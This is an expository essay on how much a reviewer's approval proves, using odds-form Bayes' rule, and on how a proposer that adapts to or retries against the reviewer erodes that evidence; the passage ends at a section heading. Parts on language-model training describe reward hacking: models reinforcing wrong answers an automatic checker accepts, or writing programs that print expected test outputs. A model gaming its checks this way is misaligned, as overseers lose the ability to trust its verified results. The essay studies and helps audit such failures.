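# How much a reviewer's approval proves when the proposer adapts to the reviewer

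## What does a reviewer's approval tell you about a proposal?

In a review, someone or something other than a proposal's maker approves or rejects it. For example, a journal sends a manuscript to referees, a city office checks building plans, and a software team runs a test suite on new code before releasing it. The generator is the person, process or model that produces the proposals, and the reviewer is the person, panel, test or program that gives the verdict. A proposal is sound if it meets its goal and flawed if it does not. An ideal examination would show which it is, but reviewers rarely have the means for one, so they approve some flawed proposals and reject some sound ones.

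A reviewer's approval is evidence that a proposal is sound, not proof, and elementary probability gives an exact measure of how strong that evidence is. Its strength can change even when the reviewer doesn't, above all when the proposer learns what the reviewer accepts and changes its proposals to match.

### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The calculation uses three quantities. The prior, *p*, is the share of all the current generator's proposals that are sound, approved or not. The true approval rate, *t*, is the probability that the reviewer approves a sound proposal. The false approval rate, *f*, is the probability that the reviewer approves a flawed one. In medical testing, *t* is called sensitivity and *f* is one minus specificity, where specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative.

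A proposal is both sound and approved with probability *p* × *t*. It is both flawed and approved with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. No other kind of approval exists, so among approved proposals the share of sound ones, the posterior given approval, is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same fact looks simpler in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Dividing the sound approvals by the flawed ones gives

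posterior odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*.

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The first factor is the prior odds. The second, *t*/*f*, is the likelihood ratio of approval, *L*, and approval changes the odds only through this ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that the ratio compares how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence with how well its negation does, and that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

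Greenberg and Travis M., in *How to sort evidence from B.S*, put the ratio in everyday terms: how many times more likely is this evidence if the claim is true than if it is false? They warn against asking only how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true. Judging a reviewer by *t* alone makes this mistake. Even if a referee approves nearly all good papers, we can't tell how much their approval proves without knowing how often they approve bad ones too.

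If a generator's proposals are sound 30% of the time, and a reviewer approves 90% of sound proposals and 10% of flawed ones, then the likelihood ratio *L* is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The prior odds that a proposal is sound are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of about 3.86, so an approved proposal has a 0.79 probability of being sound. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer approves 270 of the 300 sound ones and 70 of the 700 flawed ones, so 270 of the 340 approved proposals (79%) are sound.

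Now hold *p* and *t* fixed and let only the false approval rate rise.

| *f* | *L* | Sound proposals approved, per 1,000 submitted | Flawed proposals approved, per 1,000 submitted | Posterior given approval | Posterior given rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 270 | 70 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 270 | 420 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 270 | 630 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At *f* = 0.6, an approval raises the probability of soundness only from 0.30 to 0.39. At *f* = 0.9, the reviewer approves flawed and sound proposals equally often, so *L* is 1 and an approval leaves the probability at 0.30. The reviewer passes the same 270 sound proposals in every row, so people who submit good work see no change.

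The prior also matters, so a fairly high *L* does not by itself make an approved proposal probably sound. If only 5% of proposals are sound before review and *L* = 9, approval multiplies the odds of soundness by nine, but the probability that an approved proposal is sound is only about 0.32.

### Why the false approval rate sets the ceiling

Because *t* is a probability, it is at most 1, so *L* is at most 1/*f*. A reviewer that approves 10% of flawed proposals therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, even if it approves every good one. If it approves 60% of flawed proposals, the maximum falls to about 1.7.

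In the example, improving *t* therefore helps very little. Raising *t* from 0.9 to 1 lifts the posterior from 0.79 to 0.81, while halving *f* to 0.05 lifts the posterior to 0.89. For approved proposals from this generator to be sound 95% of the time, *L* must be about 44. By the bound, no reviewer that approves more than about 2.3% of flawed proposals can reach that.

Physicians learn a version of this as the mnemonic SpPin, which the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) at Oxford teaches. When a test has very high specificity, say over 95%, a positive result tends to rule the diagnosis in. Specificity over 95% means *f* is below 0.05, which allows a likelihood ratio of 20 or more but doesn't guarantee it. A reviewer who approves 1% of flawed proposals and also 1% of sound ones has an *f* of only 0.01, but an *L* of 1.

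Tests of automatic graders show how much the two rates can differ. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the automatic reviewers that developers use in training language models, reports that one language model had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% when grading answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. So *t* is 0.838, *f* is 0.336 and *L* is about 2.5. In a different test, a specialised scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2% of correct responses but approved only 2.0% of incorrect ones, which gives an *L* of about 30. If *p* is 0.3, an approval from the first grader would raise the probability of soundness to about 0.52, and an approval from the second would raise it to about 0.93.

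The incorrect responses in the AceMath test were synthetic corruptions, not mistakes a generator made while trying to solve the problem. The arithmetic therefore can't show whether the 2.0% would hold for real mistakes.

### Rejections, and approvals that count against a proposal

The reviewer rejects sound proposals with probability 1 − *t* and flawed ones with probability 1 − *f*, so a rejection multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by the likelihood ratio (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). For a useful reviewer this ratio is below 1, and the closer it is to zero, the more a rejection lowers those odds.

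A reviewer's rejection can be much stronger evidence than their approval. When *f* is 0.6 in the running example, an approval multiplies the odds of soundness by only 1.5, while a rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers the probability of soundness from 0.30 to about 0.10. This is because the reviewer seldom rejects a sound proposal. In the extreme case, if a reviewer approves every sound proposal and 99% of flawed ones, an approval is almost no evidence of soundness, but a rejection proves the proposal is flawed.

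Some real medical tests are close to this. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a teaching article, describes a diagnostic cutoff with a reported sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. In the terms used for reviewers, *t* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.84. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of just under 1.2 and would raise a prior of 0.30 to 0.33. A negative result has a ratio of 0.125 and would lower the same prior to 0.05. The negative result is stronger evidence, but at that prior it occurs only about 12% of the time.

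The ranking of the two automatic graders also reverses for rejections. A rejection from the lenient grader multiplies the odds of correctness by about 0.24, against 0.40 for the strict one, because the strict grader rejects so much correct work that its rejections are weaker evidence of an error. A comparison of overall accuracy would miss this difference. Someone who acts on approvals should prefer the strict grader, while someone who wants to discard bad work with little effort may prefer the lenient one.

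*L* can also fall below 1. Then the reviewer approves flawed proposals at a higher rate than sound ones, and an approval is evidence that something is wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Variation in Verification*, where they had language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. On the hardest natural-language reasoning problems, the reviewers' balanced accuracy, the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, fell below one half, which happens exactly when *t* is smaller than *f*.

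Zhou and colleagues explain that the reviewer tends to solve the problem first and then approve any answer that matches its own. Suppose a question has three options and the reviewer always picks a wrong one. It never approves a correct answer, so *t* is 0. An incorrect answer matches the reviewer's own about half the time, so *f* is about 0.5. In this idealised case, every approved answer is wrong. The effect needs a short list of possible answers, and Zhou and colleagues did not find it in open-ended mathematics or in questions with ten options.

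A reviewer with *L* below 1 still provides information. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical treatment of how checking improves unreliable problem-solvers, points out that swapping the two verdicts makes such a reviewer useful. The verdicts carry no information only when *L* = 1. But only someone who knows whether *L* is above or below 1 can make this correction, and a person who takes approval at face value when *L* is below 1 will be misled more often than with no review.

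### The rates belong to a reviewer and a stream of proposals together

So far, *t* and *f* have seemed to be fixed traits of the reviewer, like a thermometer's margin of error. Many introductions present them this way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as inherently stable for practical purposes and sets aside the exceptions as an advanced topic. On that view, the prior changes from one setting to the next, but the likelihood ratio stays the same.

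The view is wrong often enough to matter. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) argue in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* that a test has a sensitivity for a disease only relative to a specified group of people. Their example is a test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody that around 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis carry. Even a test that detected the factor perfectly would miss the patients who lack it, so its sensitivity would equal the share of carriers among the patients tested. In juvenile arthritis that share rises with the age at which the disease began, so the same test has a higher *t* in a group whose disease began later.

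The false approval rate varies for a similar reason. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* notes much evidence that specificity varies with the other conditions that people without the disease have, since some of these resemble the disease closely enough to trigger the test. Flawed proposals also vary, from those whose flaws the reviewer catches at once to those whose flaws it nearly always misses. A reviewer's *f* is therefore an average over whatever mix of flawed proposals it receives.

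Physicians call this variation the spectrum effect, and it can be large. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical doctor who reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first report compared hospital patients who had clear infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested the general population, which includes many borderline cases, and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is about 32 in the first report and 9 in the second. If 10% of the doctor's own patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first report's figures and a 50% chance using the second's.

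The same article gives the real example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 among people with higher blood pressure and 17.0 among people with lower blood pressure. The effect is not universal. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how well the test performed.

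Zhou and colleagues measured the equivalent for 15 language models, using each as both generator and reviewer. They calculated false approval rates only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so that differences in problem difficulty could not explain the result. One reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Its false approval rates were therefore 0.32 and 0.83. By the bound 1/*f*, its approval could multiply the odds that an answer was correct by at most 3.1 for the weaker model and 1.2 for the stronger one. The weaker model's mistakes tended to be easy to spot, such as self-contradictions, while the stronger model's wrong answers followed coherently from an early slip. An approved answer from the stronger model may still be more likely to be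 correct, because its prior is higher, but the approval adds little to that likelihood.

Aksu's proof of the odds rule assumes that, given whether an answer is correct, the reviewer's errors are independent of the generator's. The rule holds without this assumption for any stream, provided that *t* and *f* are the rates on that stream. The assumption would let someone measure *L* once and use it for a new generator, but the reviewer in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did not satisfy it.

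Han (2026) concludes in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that the false approval rate must be estimated from the generator's own errors, not from synthetic errors or another generator's. By that standard, the 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM describes its performance on artificial corruptions, and a likelihood ratio of 30 is a guess about any real generator. In Zhou and colleagues' study, changing the generator raised the false approval rate from 0.32 to 0.83, even though the generators received no feedback from the reviewer and so could not learn what it would accept.

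## How does adaptation change the likelihood ratio and the posterior?

Zhou and colleagues changed the false approval rate by swapping one generator for another. The rate can also change when a single generator's output changes over time. A generator adapts when it changes what it proposes because of what it knows or has learned about the reviewer's verdicts. Students adapt when they study a teacher's old marking, and so does a language model that is rewarded in training for answers that pass a checking program.

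Adaptation usually lowers the likelihood ratio *L*. The posterior, which is the probability that an approved proposal is sound, may fall, stay the same or rise.

### The false approval rate is an average over flaws

Sort a generator's flawed proposals into kinds, so that the reviewer has the same chance of approving every proposal of a given kind. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of flawed proposals that belong to kind *i*, and *a*ᵢ the reviewer's chance of approving that kind. The false approval rate is then a weighted average:

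*f* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ.

The *a*'s describe the reviewer's skill, and the *w*'s describe the generator's mix of flaws. Even if every *a*ᵢ stays the same, *f* rises if the generator makes fewer of the flaws the reviewer usually catches and more of the flaws it usually misses.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of flaw, and the reviewer always catches nine of them and always misses the tenth. Then *f* is 0.1. If the generator changes so that half of its flawed proposals have the tenth flaw, *f* rises to 0.5. If all of them do, *f* is 1, even though the reviewer would still catch the other nine kinds. Retesting the reviewer on the old mix of flaws would still give 0.1, which is far too low for the new mix.

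Some analyses assume that this can't happen. In *Learn from What We HAVE*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) study robots that must choose between actions, such as pushing or pulling a door. They prove that choosing with a reviewer's help beats taking the generator's first suggestion whenever the reviewer is right more than half the time. Their basic proof assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every action and that its accuracy is independent of the generator's, though an extension drops the independence assumption. In their numerical example the reviewer is right 90% of the time, so *t* is 0.9, *f* is 0.1 and *L* is 9. If accuracy were the same for every action, no generator could change those numbers, because the reviewer would miss every flaw equally often.

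A generator can therefore adapt to a reviewer's mistakes only if the mistakes repeat. Han measures repetition with a correlation, ρ, between two verdicts on the same flawed proposal. Han's subject is a series of checks that a proposal must pass one after another, but the same mathematics covers a generator that copies its own successes. Suppose it makes each kind of flaw in proportion to how often the reviewer approved that kind before. Its new false approval rate is

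*f* + ρ(1 − *f*).

If the reviewer's mistakes are purely random, ρ is 0 and *f* stays at 0.1. The generator gains nothing by copying, though it could still resubmit a proposal until it passed. If the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same proposal, ρ is 1 and *f* rises from 0.1 to 1 in a single round. With ρ at 0.3, the value in Han's main numerical example, *f* rises from 0.1 to 0.37.

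### How steady pressure pushes the ratio toward one

Most generators change more gradually than this. Suppose the reviewer's verdicts are repeatable, and that feedback makes each proposal the reviewer would approve *k* times as likely, relative to each one it would reject. Among flawed proposals, approved and rejected ones used to occur in the ratio *f* to 1 − *f*. Now they occur in the ratio *kf* to 1 − *f*, so the new false approval rate is

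*f*′ = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

The same step for sound proposals gives *t*′ = *kt* / (*kt* + 1 − *t*). Dividing one by the other and simplifying gives the new likelihood ratio:

*L*′ = (*k* + (1 − *f*)/*f*) / (*k* + (1 − *t*)/*t*).

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the ratio is (*k* + 9)/(*k* + 0.11). As *k* grows, the 9 and the 0.11 matter less, so the ratio approaches 1.

| *k* | True approval rate | False approval rate | *L* |
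|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no adaptation) | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.182 | 5.21 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.526 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.917 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.01 |

The true approval rate also rises, but it starts close to its maximum, so nearly all of the change is in *f*. Even weak pressure can compound over many rounds. If each round of feedback makes approved proposals 10% more likely relative to rejected ones, *k* reaches 10 after about 24 rounds and 100 after about 48.

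A stricter reviewer delays the fall in *L* but doesn't prevent it. If *f* starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, *L* starts at 90 and falls to 10.8 at *k* = 10, 2.0 at *k* = 100 and 1.1 at *k* = 1,000. When the initial false approval rate is a tenth as high, it takes about ten times as much pressure to bring *L* down to the same level near 1.

By this formula, only a reviewer with an *f* of exactly zero is safe, since zero times *k* is zero. Even that reviewer is less protected than the formula implies, because the formula only accounts for changes in how often the generator makes proposals it already makes. A generator that searches may find a flaw it has never produced before.

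A rise in *f* lowers *L* unless *t* rises at least in proportion. Elie and Coste (2008) make a similar distinction in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, a study of cervical smear tests on 1,781 women. They call a spectrum effect a spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios also vary, because only then does the probability of disease after a test result change. If a reviewer already approves 90% of sound proposals, *t* can grow by at most a ninth, so *L* must fall if *f* grows by more than that.

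### Which prior does the posterior fall to?

When the likelihood ratio *L* is close to 1, the posterior is close to the prior. But adaptation may also have changed the prior, so a low *L* doesn't show whether approved proposals are good or bad.

In the example from the previous section, 30% of 1,000 proposals are sound, and the reviewer approves 270 sound proposals and 70 flawed ones, so the posterior odds that an approved proposal is sound are 270 to 70. Adaptation lowers these odds if it multiplies the number of approved flawed proposals by a larger factor than the number of approved sound ones, and raises them if it does the reverse. The odds differ greatly across the three cases below.

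In **repackaging**, the generator learns to present all its proposals in the form the reviewer likes, but it gets no better or worse at the work, so 30% of them are still sound. An applicant for research funding, for example, might learn which headings, phrases and budget tables a committee expects. At *k* = 10, approved sound proposals rise from 270 to 297 and approved flawed ones from 70 to 368, so the posterior falls from 0.79 to 0.45. At *k* = 100 it is 0.32, and with more pressure it approaches the original prior of 0.30.

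**Filtering.** The generator makes more of whatever the reviewer approves and less of whatever it rejects, across its whole output. Approved sound and approved flawed proposals grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 270 to 70 and the posterior at 0.79. But the rejected proposals, which were 95% flawed, become rarer, so the prior rises to 0.67 at *k* = 10 and 0.78 at *k* = 100. *L* falls to 1.88 and then 1.09, exactly as it does under repackaging. Approval adds little because the generator already makes few of the proposals the reviewer would reject.

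Flawed proposals that pass review often take less work to make than sound ones. For example, a program that prints the expected answers to a few known tests is easier to write than one that solves the problem. Suppose adaptation multiplies the number of approved flawed proposals by 20 relative to approved sound ones. The odds that an approved proposal is sound become 270 to 1,400, so the posterior is 0.16. An approved proposal is now less likely to be sound than a random, unreviewed proposal was before the generator adapted. The posterior falls below the original prior whenever this relative increase is greater than the original likelihood ratio *L*, which was 9.

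The table uses *k* = 10 for repackaging and filtering. For shortcuts, it multiplies approved sound proposals by 10 and approved flawed ones by 200, relative to rejected proposals.

| | Prior | *t* | *f* | *L* | Posterior given approval | Share of proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.00 | 0.79 | 34% |
| Repackaging | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 67% |
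| Filtering | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 84% |
| Shortcuts | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.16 | 96% |

Theory predicts filtering for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for some outputs and not others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) considers a language model that earns a reward when an automatic checker accepts its answer and pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The paper starts from a known result about the best possible outcome of such training. For each question, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is its original probability, multiplied by e^(1/β) if the checker accepts the answer, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where β is the strength of the penalty. This is the reweighting formula with *k* = e^(1/β), so a β of about 0.43 gives *k* = 10. Accepted right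 answers and accepted wrong answers to the same question keep their original ratio however weak the penalty is.

This guarantee applies to each question separately, so the posterior can still fall for someone who pools approvals across questions. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of attempts at an easy question, and 5% of those approvals are wrong. It approves only 10% of attempts at a hard question, and half of those approvals are wrong. With equal numbers of attempts at each, 10% of all approvals are wrong. After strong filtering, the reviewer approves almost every attempt at both questions. The hard question's share of approvals rises from a ninth to half, so 27.5% of all approvals are now wrong. In Li, Pandey and Chen's small test environment, pure filtering raised the pooled share of wrong approvals by 5.7 percentage points in this way.

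Real training can depart from pure filtering in either direction. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when accepted errors grow faster than correct answers. They assume a fixed reviewer that approves every correct answer, and a generator that improves its approval rate in tiny steps. Two forces then decide whether errors become a larger share of approvals:

- Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of approvals, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them.
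- The changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct answers. If they do, this adds to the growth of errors. If they do the opposite, it can outweigh the first force and shrink the share.

Moya and colleagues simulated this on a simple choice problem with different starting shares of errors among approvals. With a starting share of 10%, correct answers became more common as approval rose. At 30%, they became more common for a while and then less common, and at 50% they became less common throughout. The 30% run is the most worrying for anyone who relies on early results, because the generator's early improvement reversed while its approval rate kept rising.

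The number of sound proposals that get approved can rise even as the posterior falls. Suppose the approval rate rises from 50% to 90% while the posterior falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Out of 1,000 proposals, the number both approved and sound rises from 400 to 540. If the posterior fell to 0.4 instead, that number would drop to 360. Moya and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for the second case, in which the reward rises and the number of correct answers falls.

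Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that a checker's errors are likely to become shortcuts when the generator can reuse them across questions. When a single model learns from many questions at once, a wrong answer becomes more likely with each question on which the checker accepts it and less likely with each question on which the checker rejects it. A wrong answer that the checker accepts on most questions therefore tends to spread, while an isolated mistake in the checker may do little harm. In their experiments, whether a wrong answer spread or faded also depended on the size of the training steps.

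### What if the generator honestly improves?

The main objection is that learning from a reviewer is often good. An engineer whose designs keep failing review because they lack a load calculation will probably start doing the calculation, which makes the designs better. If this adaptation also lowers *L*, it seems perverse to call the change a loss.

The objection is right about the posterior, as the example with ten kinds of flaw shows. Of 1,000 proposals, 300 are sound and 700 are flawed, with 70 of each kind. The reviewer approves 90% of the sound proposals, always catches nine kinds of flaw and always misses the tenth. Suppose the engineer learns from every rejection and stops making the nine kinds of flaw the reviewer catches. Those 630 proposals are now sound, so the prior rises from 0.30 to 0.93. The reviewer approves 837 of the 930 sound proposals and all 70 flawed ones, so the posterior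 rises from 0.79 to 0.92.

But every flawed proposal now has the flaw that the reviewer misses. So *f* is 1, *L* has fallen from 9 to 0.9, and approval very slightly lowers the probability that a design is sound. All 93 rejections are mistakes. The engineer's designs deserve more trust than before because the engineer is better, but the reviewer's verdict on any particular design no longer helps.

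Suppose a second engineer responds to the same rejections by replacing the 630 obvious flaws with flaws that the reviewer misses. The prior stays at 0.30, and the reviewer approves 270 sound designs and 700 flawed ones. For this engineer too, *t* is 0.9, *f* is 1 and *L* is 0.9. The likelihood ratio is the same for both engineers, but the posterior probability that an approved design is sound is 0.92 for the first and 0.28 for the second.

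The first engineer's fall in *L* is hard to avoid. Feedback helps a generator remove the flaws that the reviewer can see, so the flaws that remain are mostly ones the reviewer can't see. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern across language models that had not adapted to their reviewers, with review raising accuracy less for the more capable models. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. Among the answers that GPT-4o approved, the gap was only 2.5 points.

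By Bayes' rule, the posterior rises if adaptation multiplies the prior odds by a larger factor than it divides *L* by. In the running example, *L* falls from 9 to 1.88, a factor of about 4.8, so the generator must raise its prior from 0.30 to more than 0.67 for the posterior to rise. Filtering at *k* = 10 raises the prior to exactly the break-even value, so the posterior does not change.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, formally distinguish improvement from gaming. Informally, adaptation is improvement if it raises the true quality of what the reviewer is judging, and gaming if it changes the verdict but not the quality. Their example is a company that screens software engineers partly by how much they contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this will contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers,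 that is improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions change the verdict without making anyone a better engineer, which is gaming. Applicants do the same thing in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell which it is by watching their behaviour.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that produces improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause quality. Whether a rule produces improvement depends on how hard the features are to change, as well as on whether the rule uses a cause of quality. Suppose contributions don't cause skill, but applicants find it easier to raise both together than to inflate their contributions alone. A rule based only on contributions will still make applicants more skilled.

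Their formal measure of improvement is the average change in quality across everyone who responds to the rule. For a generator, this corresponds to the change in the prior. By that measure, filtering counts as improvement, and repackaging counts as gaming because it doesn't change the prior. The measure does not include the reviewer's ability to tell sound proposals from flawed ones, so a reviewer could score well on it while *L* falls to 1. That result may satisfy someone who wants better proposals, but not someone who has to decide whether to trust a particular approval.

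Honest improvement and gaming can also occur together. Much of the early research on strategic classification, which studies how people respond to automated decisions about them, assumed that people only game the rule. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes later work in which they can do either. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) puts both into one model, in which when people manipulate depends on the rule. A reviewer who changes the rule may therefore turn some gaming into improvement, or the reverse.

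### When only flawed proposals adapt

The three cases assume that sound proposals also become better suited to the reviewer, but this may not happen. People with sound proposals may expect them to pass on merit, while people with unsound ones have a strong reason to study the reviewer. In that case, the true approval rate stays at 0.9 and only *f* rises.

*L* falls below 1 once *f* exceeds *t*. In the running example, the odds that the reviewer approves a flawed proposal start at 1 to 9, and *L* reaches 1 when they rise to 9 to 1, at *k* = 81. Since *f* can't exceed 1, *L* can't fall below *t*, which is 0.9 in this example. *L* can fall lower for a reviewer that rejects more sound work. The strict mathematics grader that rejected 39.2% of correct responses could reach an *L* of 0.61 if only the incorrect responses adapted to it.

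Adaptation changes the evidential value of a rejection much more than that of an approval. At *k* = 1,000, with a prior of 0.30, the reviewer rejects 30 of the 300 sound proposals and only about 6 of the 700 flawed ones. A rejected proposal is therefore more likely to be sound (probability 0.83) than an approved one (0.28).

Approval can count against the thing approved, as it did in a study of website certification. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, examined more than 500,000 popular websites using safety ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor. Of the sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. If certified sites were a small part of the list, a seal multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45. Most certified sites were still trustworthy because the prior was so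 high.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman attributes the result to which sites applied. The certifiers did little to verify sites' trustworthiness, so bad sites could get a seal, and the sites that sought one were less trustworthy than average. This mechanism differs from changing a proposal to suit the reviewer, but it has the same effect on someone who relies on the seal.

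TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that an average of 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither point answers the criticism, because a 12% rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were worse than the others, and the required changes could have been real improvements or repackaging. Edelman's comparison has limits too. It treats SiteAdvisor's ratings as the truth, and Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. It also compares certified sites with all other sites, so TRUSTe might still have certified the better applicants.

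Generators can also differ in how well they adapt, and approval then becomes evidence of that skill. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a model in which people differ both in how they would naturally act and in how easily they can exaggerate. As the stakes rise, or exaggeration gets easier, a person's actions reveal more about their ability to exaggerate and less about how they would naturally act.

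The same effect appears in the running example if half of all proposals come from generators that repackage their work with *k* = 100, the other half come from generators that don't adapt, and 30% are sound in each group. An approval then multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by about 1.9 and the odds that it came from a repackager by about 2.8, so it is stronger evidence that the generator repackages its work than that the proposal is sound.

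Frankel and Kartik also find that people's actions can become less informative to the original observers when additional observers see them. For instance, a certificate designed for customers could become less useful to them once lenders also relied on it, because applicants would have more to gain from earning it.

### How to tell the cases apart

The cases rest on different assumptions about what is easy for the generator. Repackaging requires that the generator can change a proposal's form but not its quality. Filtering requires that the generator gains as much from an approved proposal when it is flawed as when it is sound. Shortcuts require that a flawed proposal that passes takes less effort to produce than a sound one. Honest improvement is likely when fixing a flaw is easier than hiding it, or when the generator cares about the quality of the work for its own sake.

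The verdicts alone can't show which assumption holds, since the approval rate rises in every case. Moya and colleagues prove a strong version of this for training. Suppose two situations have the same reviewer and generator, but every approved answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The reviewer gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds the same way and produces the same records. Any alarm based on those records, including every answer, verdict and internal state of the model, would go off equally often in both. The proof assumes that nobody has other information about which answers are correct.

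The approval rate limits how much an approval can raise the probability that a proposal is sound. If the reviewer approves a share *A* of all proposals, the posterior is *pt*/*A*. Because *t* is at most 1, an approval can multiply the prior by at most 1/*A*, which is 1.19 for a reviewer who approves 84% of proposals. A high approval rate therefore means that an approval adds little to the prior, but we can't tell from the rate whether the prior is 0.16 or 0.67.

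To find that out, someone has to audit a sample of proposals, checking them with a method that is more reliable than the review but takes more work. Auditing a random sample of all proposals gives the prior, and auditing a random sample of approved ones gives the posterior. Comparing both with their values before adaptation shows which case applies.

| | Prior | Posterior given approval |
|---|---|---|
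| Repackaging | Unchanged | Falls |
| Filtering | Rises | Unchanged |
| Shortcuts with a large advantage | Falls | Falls |
| Honest improvement that outpaces the fall in *L* | Rises | Rises |

A prior that rises while the posterior falls suggests a milder shortcut. For example, suppose that, relative to rejected proposals, approved sound proposals become ten times as common and approved flawed ones twenty times as common. The prior then rises from 0.30 to 0.57, but the posterior falls from 0.79 to 0.66.

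The two audits and the approval rate *A* also give the true approval rate *t* and the false approval rate *f*, since *t* = posterior × *A* / prior and *f* = (1 − posterior) × *A* / (1 − prior). For repackaging, an approval rate of 0.665, a prior of 0.30 and a posterior of 0.446 give a *t* of 0.99 and an *f* of 0.53.

These figures can't show whether *f* rose because the generator adapted or because the reviewer became careless. To check, someone can mix proposals from before the change into the reviewer's new ones so that they don't stand out. If the reviewer still approves about 10% of the flawed old proposals, its skill on those flaws hasn't declined, and the higher *f* comes from the new proposals.

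## What does approval mean when a generator can try until something passes?

A generator can win more approvals without adapting, just by trying again after each rejection. The reviewer's skill and the generator's mix of flaws stay the same, so each verdict is as reliable as before. But people outside the review often hear only that something passed, which is more likely over several tries than on a single one.

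The effect of repeated attempts depends on what stays fixed between them. A researcher who analyses one hypothesis in ten ways is trying to get the same claim approved each time, which lowers the likelihood ratio *L* for that claim. If a program instead writes ten different solutions and submits the one that passes its tests, *L* for that solution can stay the same while the prior falls.

### One claim, many attempts

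Suppose a claim is false and the reviewer approves it with probability *f* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a true claim the chance is 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ, and *L* for the report "something passed" is the second expression divided by the first. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1:

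| Attempts | Chance that a true claim passes at least once | Chance that a false claim does | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

With a prior of 0.30, a pass on a single attempt raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.79. Learning that at least one of ten attempts passed raises it to 0.40, and at least one of thirty, to 0.31.

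The evidence disappears because nobody reports the rejections. In this example, an approval multiplies the odds by nine and a rejection divides them by nine. If the claim fails once and then passes, the full record has an *L* of 1. If it fails twice and then passes, *L* is 1/9, and the claim is less likely to be true than before any review.

This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent across attempts. If the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same claim, resubmitting it achieves nothing and *f* stays at 0.1. Fixed blind spots therefore protect a reviewer from a generator that resubmits, even though they expose it to a generator that copies its own past successes.

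Secret retrying also harms people who don't do it. Suppose half of all claimants try once, the other half try up to thirty times, and nobody reports how often they tried. A false claim then passes with probability 0.53 and a true one with probability 0.95, so *L* is 1.8 for every approved claim, including those that passed on their only attempt.

### Statistical significance as the reviewer

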